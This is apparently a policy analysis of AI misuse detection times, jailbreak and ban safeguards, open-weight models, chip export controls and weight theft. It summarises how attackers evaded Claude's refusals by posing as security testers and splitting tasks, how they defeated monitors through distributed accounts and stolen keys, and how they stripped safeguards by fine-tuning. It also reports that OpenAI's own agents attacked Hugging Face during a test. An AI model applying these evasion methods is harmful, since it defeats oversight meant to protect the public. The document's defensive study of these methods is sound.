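Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number the attacker can make per day, and E(r) is the time lost to safeguards. p_pre and p_post give the chance of success after a given time without and with safeguards, respectively.

For example, a project that needs 200 answers at ten a day takes 20 days. If the company bans the attacker after every 40 answers, the attacker needs four replacement accounts. If each account takes three days to replace, that adds 12 days. If finding jailbreaks takes another eight days, the attacker needs 40 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 20. The risk falls because some people who would have worked for 20 days won't persist for 40.

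A timed test would measure how often the company would really ban an attacker, which this method needs to know. The main test can show when the software would order a ban, but not how long a flag would wait for a reviewer in a busy week. Clymer and colleagues believe testers need to study ways around the identity checks only once per set of checks. That seems optimistic, because the price of a black-market account could change while the checks stay the same.

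Their plan would also give the company a longer deadline of one month to fix the safeguards themselves after a test predicted that the risk would cross its limit. In their simulation, the risk took three months to reach the limit after somebody released a universal jailbreak, so one month was soon enough. They call the one-month figure arbitrary and warn that it would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few days. They also describe the calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs.

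The safety case follows the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which sets out five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute wants outside experts to gather some of the evidence or review it.

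The institute also separates system safeguards, which stop users from getting harmful answers, from access safeguards, which keep attackers out entirely. A timed test of bans would provide evidence about access safeguards, and repeating it would show whether they still worked as attackers changed their methods.

### False alarms and privacy

A company can usually detect misuse sooner by making its monitors more sensitive, but the monitors will then flag more innocent customers. In Greenblatt's example, people review the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. On a service with a million legitimate requests a day, a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would produce 1,000 false alarms. If attackers sent 100 harmful requests on the same day and the monitor caught 5% of them, it would add five correct alarms, so about one alarm in 200 would be correct.

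If each review took ten minutes, the company would need about 21 people working eight hours a day to keep up. With ten people, the backlog would grow by about 525 cases a day. After two weeks, a new case would wait another 15 days if staff reviewed cases in order. A more sensitive monitor could therefore shorten the time to the first flag but lengthen the time to containment. Reviewing the most serious cases first would help if the software could recognise them.

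Automatic bans would avoid the queue but would be very unfair at this error rate. A biologist who made 1,000 legitimate requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. One reply to Greenblatt's essay imagines a student in this position, who switches to a competitor with weaker safeguards and might even pay more. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to tolerate some misuse.

In the safety case, the company first suspends a suspicious account temporarily, then warns the user, and bans them only if they continue. This protects customers who trigger the monitor by accident, but it also gives attackers more time, and the warning may help them work out what to avoid. Counting how many innocent accounts the company suspends or bans in a timed test would help it weigh the harm to legitimate customers against catching attackers sooner.

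Reading customers' conversations also intrudes on their privacy. Greenblatt suggests removing some personal details before review and telling customers that requests to powerful models, like emails to a contractor, aren't private. That may be reasonable for a specialised biology service, but it is harder to accept for a general chatbot, where people discuss their health or their marriages.

Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no record of their requests. Filters can still check each request as it arrives, but the AI company can't compare it with last week's, and a reviewer may have nothing to read. Storing only the number and type of alarms on each account would reveal repeated patterns, though a reviewer would struggle to tell an attacker from a toxicologist. A timed test should report results for these accounts separately, because an attacker who can get one may go undetected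 for much longer than the company's overall median detection time.

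## How quickly has real misuse been detected?

Without published red-team tests, the public evidence on detection times comes from real incidents. Companies seldom publish the date the misuse began, and sometimes they don't publish the date they noticed it either.

The next table gives the known dates for three cases in which outsiders misused a model and one in which OpenAI's own agents attacked another company during a test.

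| Case | Start | First signal | Containment | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude (GTG-1002) | Not public | Mid-September 2025 (day not public) | Bans over the next ten days (dates not public) | November 13, 2025 |
| Copying of Claude by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Not public | Not public | Not public | February 23, 2026 |
| Use of METR's stolen API key | March 2026 (day not public) | About three weeks later (day not public) | Soon after the first signal (day not public) | August 31, 2026 |
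| Comparison: OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | Hugging Face noticed by July 16 (day not public); OpenAI recognised its agents on July 20 | Attack ended July 13; OpenAI moved to contain the agents on July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face); the following week (OpenAI) |

Of the three cases involving outsiders, only METR's allows a reasonable estimate of how long the misuse went unnoticed. In that case, the customer reported it.

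### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) identifies the group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, as sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

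The attackers got past the model's refusals by posing as employees of cybersecurity firms who were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection. A filter that judged each request separately would probably have missed them, so the case is good evidence for monitoring accounts over time.

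Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It made the case public about two months after the first signal, but didn't say when the group had started. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, dates this one to September 2025. If the campaign began that month, detection took about two weeks at most. But MITRE may have taken the date from Anthropic, which gave September only as the month it detected the campaign.

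Two weeks would be a long time for attackers working at this pace. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude scanned a target, found a weakness and got inside within one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy a database and sort through the data. An attacker could go from the first scan to the stolen data in three to ten hours, so even a company that met the one-day threshold in the informal proposal for APIs could be too slow to protect the first victim.

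Banning the accounts may not have ended the break-ins, because the group appears to have given other teams its access to the victims' networks. The time to containment measures how long it took to stop attackers from using Claude, but their victims may remain at risk well after that.

### Copying Claude through fake accounts

Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing so through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

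Anthropic gave no dates for the first request, the first alarm or the bans, so nobody outside the company can calculate a detection time. With 16 million exchanges in total, a great deal of copying got through, but it could have taken a few weeks or a year.

Bans did little to contain the copying. Just Security reports that the developers reached Claude through proxy services, businesses that resell access and hide who is using it. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests to make it harder to spot.

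Public accusations didn't stop it either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes another 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, and over 23 million to Moonshot between May and July. The largest campaign came from Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges in those three months, about nine times the total Anthropic reported for the first three developers. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

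The 14 days are the period over which Anthropic counted the traffic, not the time it took to catch DeepSeek. Better detection may also explain part of the higher totals, since Anthropic can count only the copying it recognises.

OpenAI and Google disclosed similar copying of their own models in February 2026. According to Just Security, signs of it go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI may have known about the copying and acted against it long before disclosing it, so the gap of more than a year between those signs and the disclosure isn't a detection time.

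### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that lets a customer's software use the customer's account. In March 2026, somebody stole one from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and used it for three weeks.

METR (2026) explains that one of its researchers had put an AI agent on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had built the software with AI, and a flaw in it silently switched off the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The thief found the server and asked the agent for its API key.

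Over the next three weeks, the thief used credits worth about $600,000, or roughly $29,000 a day. The company that makes the model had given METR the credits for free, so the figure is their commercial value and not a direct loss, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR's staff eventually realised that the increase in usage didn't come from their tests, cut off the stolen key and alerted the AI company, which METR doesn't name.

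METR gives three reasons why it took so long to notice:

- Its tests often use huge amounts of computing and produce odd error messages, so neither seemed alarming.
- Its usage dashboard didn't show every user which requests had exceeded the account's limits.
- The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on the key.

METR has since added spending alerts where possible and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys. The AI company could also have noticed the jump, but METR mentions no warning from it. The three weeks therefore measure how long METR, the customer, took to raise the alarm. Nobody has published how long the company's monitoring would have taken, or what the thief used the model for.

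Other thieves have used stolen keys for about as long. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, according to Anthropic. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic hasn't published the exact dates of either case.

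An attacker is harder to detect with a stolen key than with a new account, because the requests appear to come from an established customer. Identity checks don't help, since the real customer has already passed them. The activist made detection even harder by rotating between keys, so the hacking blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

### OpenAI's own agents

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The company disclosed the attack on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The finding came nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

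OpenAI was running the agents to measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses on its public service, as ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* explains. The nine days therefore can't show how soon OpenAI would catch a customer doing the same thing. With the filters on, it might have blocked the attack or noticed it sooner.

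Still, tracing these agents should have been easier in some ways, because OpenAI ran the test itself, had no customer's privacy to protect, and didn't have to identify who was behind a false name. Even so, it took more than a week, and Hugging Face had announced the attack four days earlier.

Model safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Its security team asked a commercial AI model to analyse records of the attack, but the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. ThreatDown, a security company, doesn't say how much time the team lost.

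### Other cases from 2026

Anthropic's report on misuse covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The report came out on September 10, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Few cases have both a start and an end date, but some have enough information to put bounds on how long the misuse lasted.

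A French advertising agency used Claude to write articles for about 70 fake news sites. Anthropic dates signs of coordination to September 11, 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. If Anthropic did not stop the operation before December, the misuse continued for at least eleven weeks after those articles appeared. Anthropic may have noticed the signs in September and taken months to act, or it may have found them later in retrospect.

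Anthropic nevertheless says it stopped this operation early, before the sites had built a real audience. They had published at least 8,913 articles, but most of those Anthropic identified drew little response. For propaganda, the number of people reached may be a better measure of success than the number of days before a ban.

A group in Russia began using Claude in mid-May 2026 to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic stopped the group by the end of August, so the work lasted at most three and a half months. The group used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance jobs, which would have made those accounts look innocent.

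The biological cases are closer to the threat that most concerns supporters of AI nonproliferation, though Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists involved meant any harm. In May 2026, one of the company's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. An investigation then uncovered a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

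The filter caught and stopped that request immediately, and Anthropic banned the accounts the same month. But the platform's operator was back within days, and then changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' models with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic was slower to find another researcher, who had planned experiments on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals over several weeks and thousands of messages. Its filters had confined this work to some of its weakest models, and it believes those models gave only limited help. In a third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller got Claude to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research. The filters allowed it because the research also had legitimate uses. The draft took about an hour, so even an alarm later the same day would have come too late to stop it.

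### Volume, linked accounts and outside tips

Unusual volume is the most obvious sign of misuse. METR noticed a jump in usage, and GTG-1002 at its peak made several requests a second, which no person could do by hand. But an organisation with many accounts can keep each one quiet. Anthropic's figures for four of the copying campaigns give these averages:

| Developer | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
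|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | Busiest day | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

An account that sends six requests a day looks like an ordinary user. Moonshot's traffic would stand out only if someone linked the accounts. The averages leave out any other requests the accounts sent, so some accounts may have been busier than the averages suggest.

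Anthropic looks for account data and irregular activity that point to a proxy network, then tries to trace the network to one organisation. This lets it ban a whole group of accounts instead of waiting for each one to do something suspicious. The fake news sites also appeared independent, but they shared the same web hosting, which let investigators connect them to a single Claude account.

Some operations were discovered because outsiders reported them. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on its own service led Anthropic to an account writing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics. In May 2026, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to leading models. It then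 shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated.

Outsiders can see things that an AI company can't, such as where a fake article appears after a model generates it. A company should record which cases began with a tip, because its own monitoring may have missed them. Counting those cases as successes for its monitoring could make the monitoring seem more effective than it is.

### Why the known cases give no average

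The cases above include only misuse that somebody caught. Undetected misuse may have been going on for longer than any of them, so these cases make detection look faster than it is.

More cases from the same kind of source wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, a large sample for this subject. But the sample couldn't include attackers whom Anthropic failed to notice, however long their attacks lasted.

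The bias also depends on when the company writes its report. Suppose 100 people start misusing a model on the same day. The company catches 50 of them after two days and another 30 after 60 days, and never catches the other 20. A report written after one month would contain 50 cases with an average detection time of two days, while one written after three months would contain 80 cases with an average of about 24 days. The company would seem to have become much slower, although its monitoring hadn't changed, and both reports would omit the 20 people it never caught.

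Companies also choose which of their known cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report aren't typical and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. This selection could make detection look slower than it usually is, since a company is unlikely to write a case study about a user it banned within minutes for requesting simple malware. The selection may offset some of the bias from undetected misuse, but nobody can say how much.

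The published durations also don't measure the same thing, so averaging them would be meaningless. METR's three weeks ended when a customer noticed, OpenAI's nine days ended when it recognised its own agents, and the eleven weeks for the fake news sites are a minimum. Most of the cases come from Anthropic, which has published unusually detailed accounts of misuse. A company that published nothing would appear to have no misuse, so Anthropic's larger share doesn't show that criminals prefer Claude.

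Outside tips could give a rough idea of how much misuse a company misses. Suppose outsiders report 20 operations in a year and the company had already found 15 of them. If the 20 were a representative sample of all misuse, the company would be catching about 75%, though with so few reports the true share could plausibly be from 51% to 91%. In practice the sample wouldn't be representative, because journalists and researchers mostly find misuse that leaves public traces, such as fake news sites, and would rarely hear about someone quietly asking a model how to alter a virus.

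## Which routes to dangerous capability do the indicators miss?

Someone who downloads a capable model and runs it on a rented server changes none of the three indicators. The server's chips are where their owner says they are, nobody has tried to jailbreak a company's hosted model, and there is no API account to monitor. All three figures could therefore improve while dangerous help became easier to get.

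### Models anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its users, ban them or take the model back. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can train it to comply again. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites AISI's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes.

Attackers may not need to retrain the model. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused to help with test attacks, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block requests for help with cyberattacks.

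Retraining can also weaken the safeguards of some closed models, because companies sell it as a service. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with ten training examples that cost less than $0.20. A count of jailbreak attempts that covers only ordinary requests would miss this retraining.

A company that makes its closed model harder to jailbreak therefore protects the public only until an open model can do the same things. Recent estimates put that delay at a few months:

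| Test | Date | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated cyberattacks | July 2026 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and calculates how long ago closed models reached the best open model's current score. The four-month lag corresponded to a gap of eight points on the index. That is a large gap for four months, since OpenAI took more than eight months to gain as much between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The October cyber figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

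AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, it did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI trusts the network comparison less because it used only a few such networks.

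It is unclear whether open models are catching up. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, so by its tests they are, but by Epoch's general index they have fallen slightly further behind. AISI didn't tune its set-up for open models, which probably made them look a little weaker than they are. However, public tests may overstate their abilities, and one informal comparison found that the gap was nearly twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, points out that both CAISI and Epoch use simple standard set-ups, without the coding tools that people normally use with these models.

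Reports of the jailbreak count should also state how far open models lag behind closed ones, separately for each kind of danger. AISI warns that its results apply only to cyberattacks, so they can't show the lag in biology, where closed models have their strongest safeguards. The appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* already proposes a trial to test whether amateurs can create dangerous weapons with a model's help. Testers could run it on the best open model after removing its safeguards.

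Such a trial would be most useful before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. But the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Slow detection of API misuse may also help open models catch up. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of copying Claude through thousands of fake accounts. If the copied answers improved Kimi K3, then misuse Anthropic could try to detect contributed to a model whose use nobody can monitor.

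### Rented chips

A chip can be in the right building and still serve a customer who isn't allowed to buy it. The Wall Street Journal found that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, had rented servers in Indonesia with about 2,300 Nvidia chips that American rules barred it from buying. According to Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, the deal was reportedly worth $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. A daily location check would not have detected the arrangement, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

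A cloud provider can see who pays for the chips, how many the customer uses, for how long and how heavily. It usually can't see what the customer is computing, and most customers with trade secrets wouldn't accept a provider that could. The name on the account may belong to a shell company, or to a reseller with its own customers. The provider can therefore notice that somebody is using 2,000 chips around the clock more easily than it can tell who benefits or what they are training.

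Until recently, American export rules didn't clearly cover renting computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that providing it was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip controls (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

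Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies that are based in certain countries or have parent companies there. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100s according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

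The rule also applies to chips already installed. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a data centre needs permission if it later starts serving such customers above the limit. Those already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and must treat missing information as a warning sign.

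These records could provide the figure that a chip count lacks, but the rule leaves some gaps:

- The limit is high enough for a serious training run. At the speeds assumed earlier, 750 H100s would complete the run of 10^24 FLOP that the draft treaty bans in about 16 days.
- It applies to one data centre or to several that work as a unit. A company could stay below it by renting from unconnected providers, though it would then struggle to use all the chips for one training run.
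- It doesn't address small groups. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, 16 H100s would cost about $8,000 a week, and together they can hold a model with a trillion parameters.

Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over remote access. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November. BIS nevertheless claims that its rules had prohibited such rentals since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects this to surprise many companies, because the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention renting.

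ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. Under Nvidia's policy, a provider with 10,000 H100s could still rent 5,000 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that triggers the government's rule.

To cover this route, a government would need to publish how much computing power providers rent out, grouped by the country of the customer's ultimate owner. Computing power rented to customers whose ultimate owner the provider couldn't identify should be listed separately, like declared but unchecked chips in a physical count.

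### Lawful sales and Chinese chips

Smuggling falls when buyers can get the same chips legally. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved customers in China for a 25% charge, while the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips remained banned. But in January 2026, ServerNews' *Безоблачно* reported that Beijing had asked Chinese technology companies to pause their orders until it decided how many domestic chips they would have to buy alongside each H200. ServerNews reported no deliveries, so the policy change doesn't show how much computing power China gained.

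Here is how lawful sales could distort the smuggling figure, with invented numbers in H100-equivalents:

| Source of China's new chips | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Imported lawfully | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Made in China | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 900,000 |

Smuggling could fall by two-thirds in a year when China gets 50% more new computing power than the year before. If the lawfully imported chips also responded to location checks, they would count as located. Both measures would then improve, even though China had gained more of the hardware that the controls were meant to limit.

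Chinese-made chips may not appear in an American count. Chips from Huawei and Cambricon are slower than Nvidia's and use more power, according to Telepolis.pl, but a company can make up some of the difference by using more chips. Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If so, the other two-thirds, roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, came from lawful imports and Chinese factories.

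The companion measure is China's total AI computing power, broken down by source as in the table. A bill in Congress, the China AI Power Report Act, would require something similar. As described in IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, it would have officials assess China's chips, factories, data centres and computing capacity every year for three years. A House committee approved its version 47–0 in January 2026, and two senators introduced a matching bill in August. The assessment would also cover attempts to evade export controls, so readers could see whether a drop in smuggling meant less computing power or only a different source.

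### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights changes neither the chip count nor the results of jailbreak tests, because the thief takes a copy and the original keeps running on the same chips with the same safeguards. The figures for API misuse might even improve, since the thief no longer needs an account.

A thief who copies a model's weights needs hardware to run them, but 16 H100s could be enough, and few chip counts would detect a gap that small. The thief can then remove the safeguards, just as users can with an open-weight model, but the stolen model may be the best in the world rather than several months behind.

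The US no longer has a specific export control on model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that the government never enforced, and BIS repealed it in the same measure that dealt with rented chips. The repeal removes one reason for companies to record where copies of their weights go, though it probably has little effect on theft, because thieves wouldn't have applied for a licence.

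Companies could measure this risk with a drill like the one for API misuse. A red team would try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights, and the company would report whether the team succeeded and how long staff took to notice. The natural deadline for noticing is the time it takes to send the file. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, which takes about two and a quarter hours to send at one gigabit a second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to a tenth of that speed, staff have about 22 hours. A thief could also send the file in small pieces over several weeks, so the drill should include slow attempts.

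### The same chips, more capability

The faster training methods improve, the faster a fixed number of unlocated chips becomes more dangerous. Scher and colleagues use an estimate equivalent to a threefold gain in efficiency each year. That rate is uncertain, so the next table also shows results for twofold and fivefold annual gains.

The calculation assumes that training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that somebody has 1,000 unlocated H100s running at half their top speed. The figures are the number of days those chips would need to train such a model.

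| | Twofold gain a year | Threefold | Fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1,170 days | 1,170 days | 1,170 days |
| After one year | 585 | 390 | 234 |
| After two years | 293 | 130 | 47 |
| After three years | 146 | 43 | 9 |

At the middle rate, a project that takes more than three years today would take six weeks in three years' time, even if the number of missing chips stayed the same. To keep the threat constant over those three years, a government would have to lower a limit of 1,000 chips to 37, or to 125 at the slower rate and 8 at the faster one. Uncertainty about efficiency therefore makes a sixteenfold difference to how many missing chips matter after three years.

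These figures are simplified. Improvements that help the largest training runs may do less for small ones, and leading companies may keep their best methods secret. The table also measures progress towards one fixed capability, so it doesn't show that the holder of 1,000 chips is catching up with the leading companies, which also benefit from better methods.

The cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster. Using a system as good as GPT-3.5 became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford University figures cited by Gomes. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trailed the best models by a year or less. A count of data-centre chips leaves out consumer cards, so an attacker who can wait a year may not need any hardware the indicator covers.

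Governments could publish two numbers each year: how many chips are unlocated, and how long those chips would take to complete a fixed dangerous training run with current methods. They should also test the best model that runs on a single consumer graphics card.

### When the indicators still help

The evidence supports two arguments for the indicators, that the strongest models are closed and that using AI on a large scale takes many chips, but neither helps much against a small group.

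Open models do trail the best closed ones. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. In AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of 32, even though the network had no active defenders. An attacker who needs the best model still has to get past a company's safeguards or steal the weights.

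The demand for chips also suggests that access to them still limits what large users can do. If older hardware or better software were a good substitute, smugglers wouldn't move hundreds of thousands of chips, and INF Tech wouldn't have made a $100 million deal to rent 2,300. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for running AI models seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power. A state that wants to run millions of AI agents needs a great many chips, so a count of missing or rented ones is relevant to that threat.

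A single attack, however, needs very little computing power. AISI estimated that a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for older closed models. For $1,000, an attacker could make about 21 attempts with GLM-5.2. Stopping the attacker from acquiring data-centre chips wouldn't prevent this, because many companies rent them out.

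A model several months behind the best can also be good enough to do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. AISI sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find flaws before attackers have anything comparable. But finding and fixing the Firefox flaws wasn't enough, because users were exposed until they received the update.

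## Who could collect and publish these figures?

Most of the data for the three indicators already exists, but the organisations that hold it have reasons to keep bad figures to themselves.

| Holder | What it knows | Why it might hide a poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Serial numbers, first buyers and replies to location checks | Evidence of diversion invites penalties and stricter rules |
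| Server makers and resellers | Who bought the chips next and where they went | They could lose customers or face charges |
| Cloud companies | Which chips are running and who pays for them | Customers want privacy, and some of the business may be illegal |
| Export officials | Licence applications, inspections and open investigations | Missing chips suggest weak enforcement or bad approvals |
| Model providers | Account logs, flags, bans and their own test results | Poor results hurt sales and could help somebody sue |
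| Outside testers | Which jailbreaks worked and how long they took | They need the company's permission for the next test |

### Chip records that disagree

Nvidia's accounts show why a government couldn't rely on one company's records. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of sales, or 18% of its revenue, to customers in Singapore, but goods shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*. At least $21 billion of goods must have gone to other countries. Nvidia now lists revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which it considers more representative, and no longer lists Singapore separately. A sale can have a billing address, a delivery address and a customer headquarters in three different countries, and the chips may since have moved to a fourth.

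The records on Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under criminal investigation, conflict too. NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?* cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's tally for the American government understated its Megaspeed sales by about 50,000 chips. Epoch's list of smuggling cases has a gap of the same size. If the two gaps are the same, Nvidia's tally may be part of the problem.

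Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that Bloomberg found large imports after Nvidia said it had cut the company off. A chip maker can refuse an order, but it may not control what server makers and resellers do with chips they already own. Officials would need to compare the chip maker's sales records with those of server makers and resellers, and with customs data.

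Export officials have the licence applications, which consist largely of what the sellers tell them. In November 2026, a congressional committee released applications from Nvidia and its rival AMD to sell chips to China. All of them described the risk of diversion as low, Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*. One was to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a company with links to Megaspeed. A risk rating that is the same in every application can't help officials decide which buyers to visit. New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of two firms that many applications named as possible installers. The offices were empty, and nobody there had heard of the firms.

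The Commerce Department also has a conflict of interest, because it approves sales and would have to report any approved chips that disappeared. Officials and members of Congress have criticised it for being too close to Nvidia, though the department says it follows national security rules closely. It would still have to collect the chip data, since it has the legal power to demand records. But another body should check the total, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

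### Inspectors and informants

BIS, the department's enforcement bureau, had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. CNAS found that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, the region at the centre of both the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. If that officer visited three sites a week, they would make about 150 visits a year and have no time left to trace chips that had stopped responding to location checks.

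The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay insiders to report smuggling. Its main terms, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, are:

- BIS would have 120 days after the bill became law to open a secure website for reports.
- It would have to begin a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days, and update the informant every 30 days while the case was active.
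- An informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected.
- Employers could not dismiss or harass staff for lawful reports, and the fines would pay for the programme.

A $100 million fine would therefore earn an informant between $10 million and $30 million. IAPS's *Issue Brief* explains that the programme copies one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has helped produce more than $6 billion in penalties over the past decade. Informants can already use other routes, including a Justice Department pilot programme described in National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, but BIS has no reward scheme of its own.

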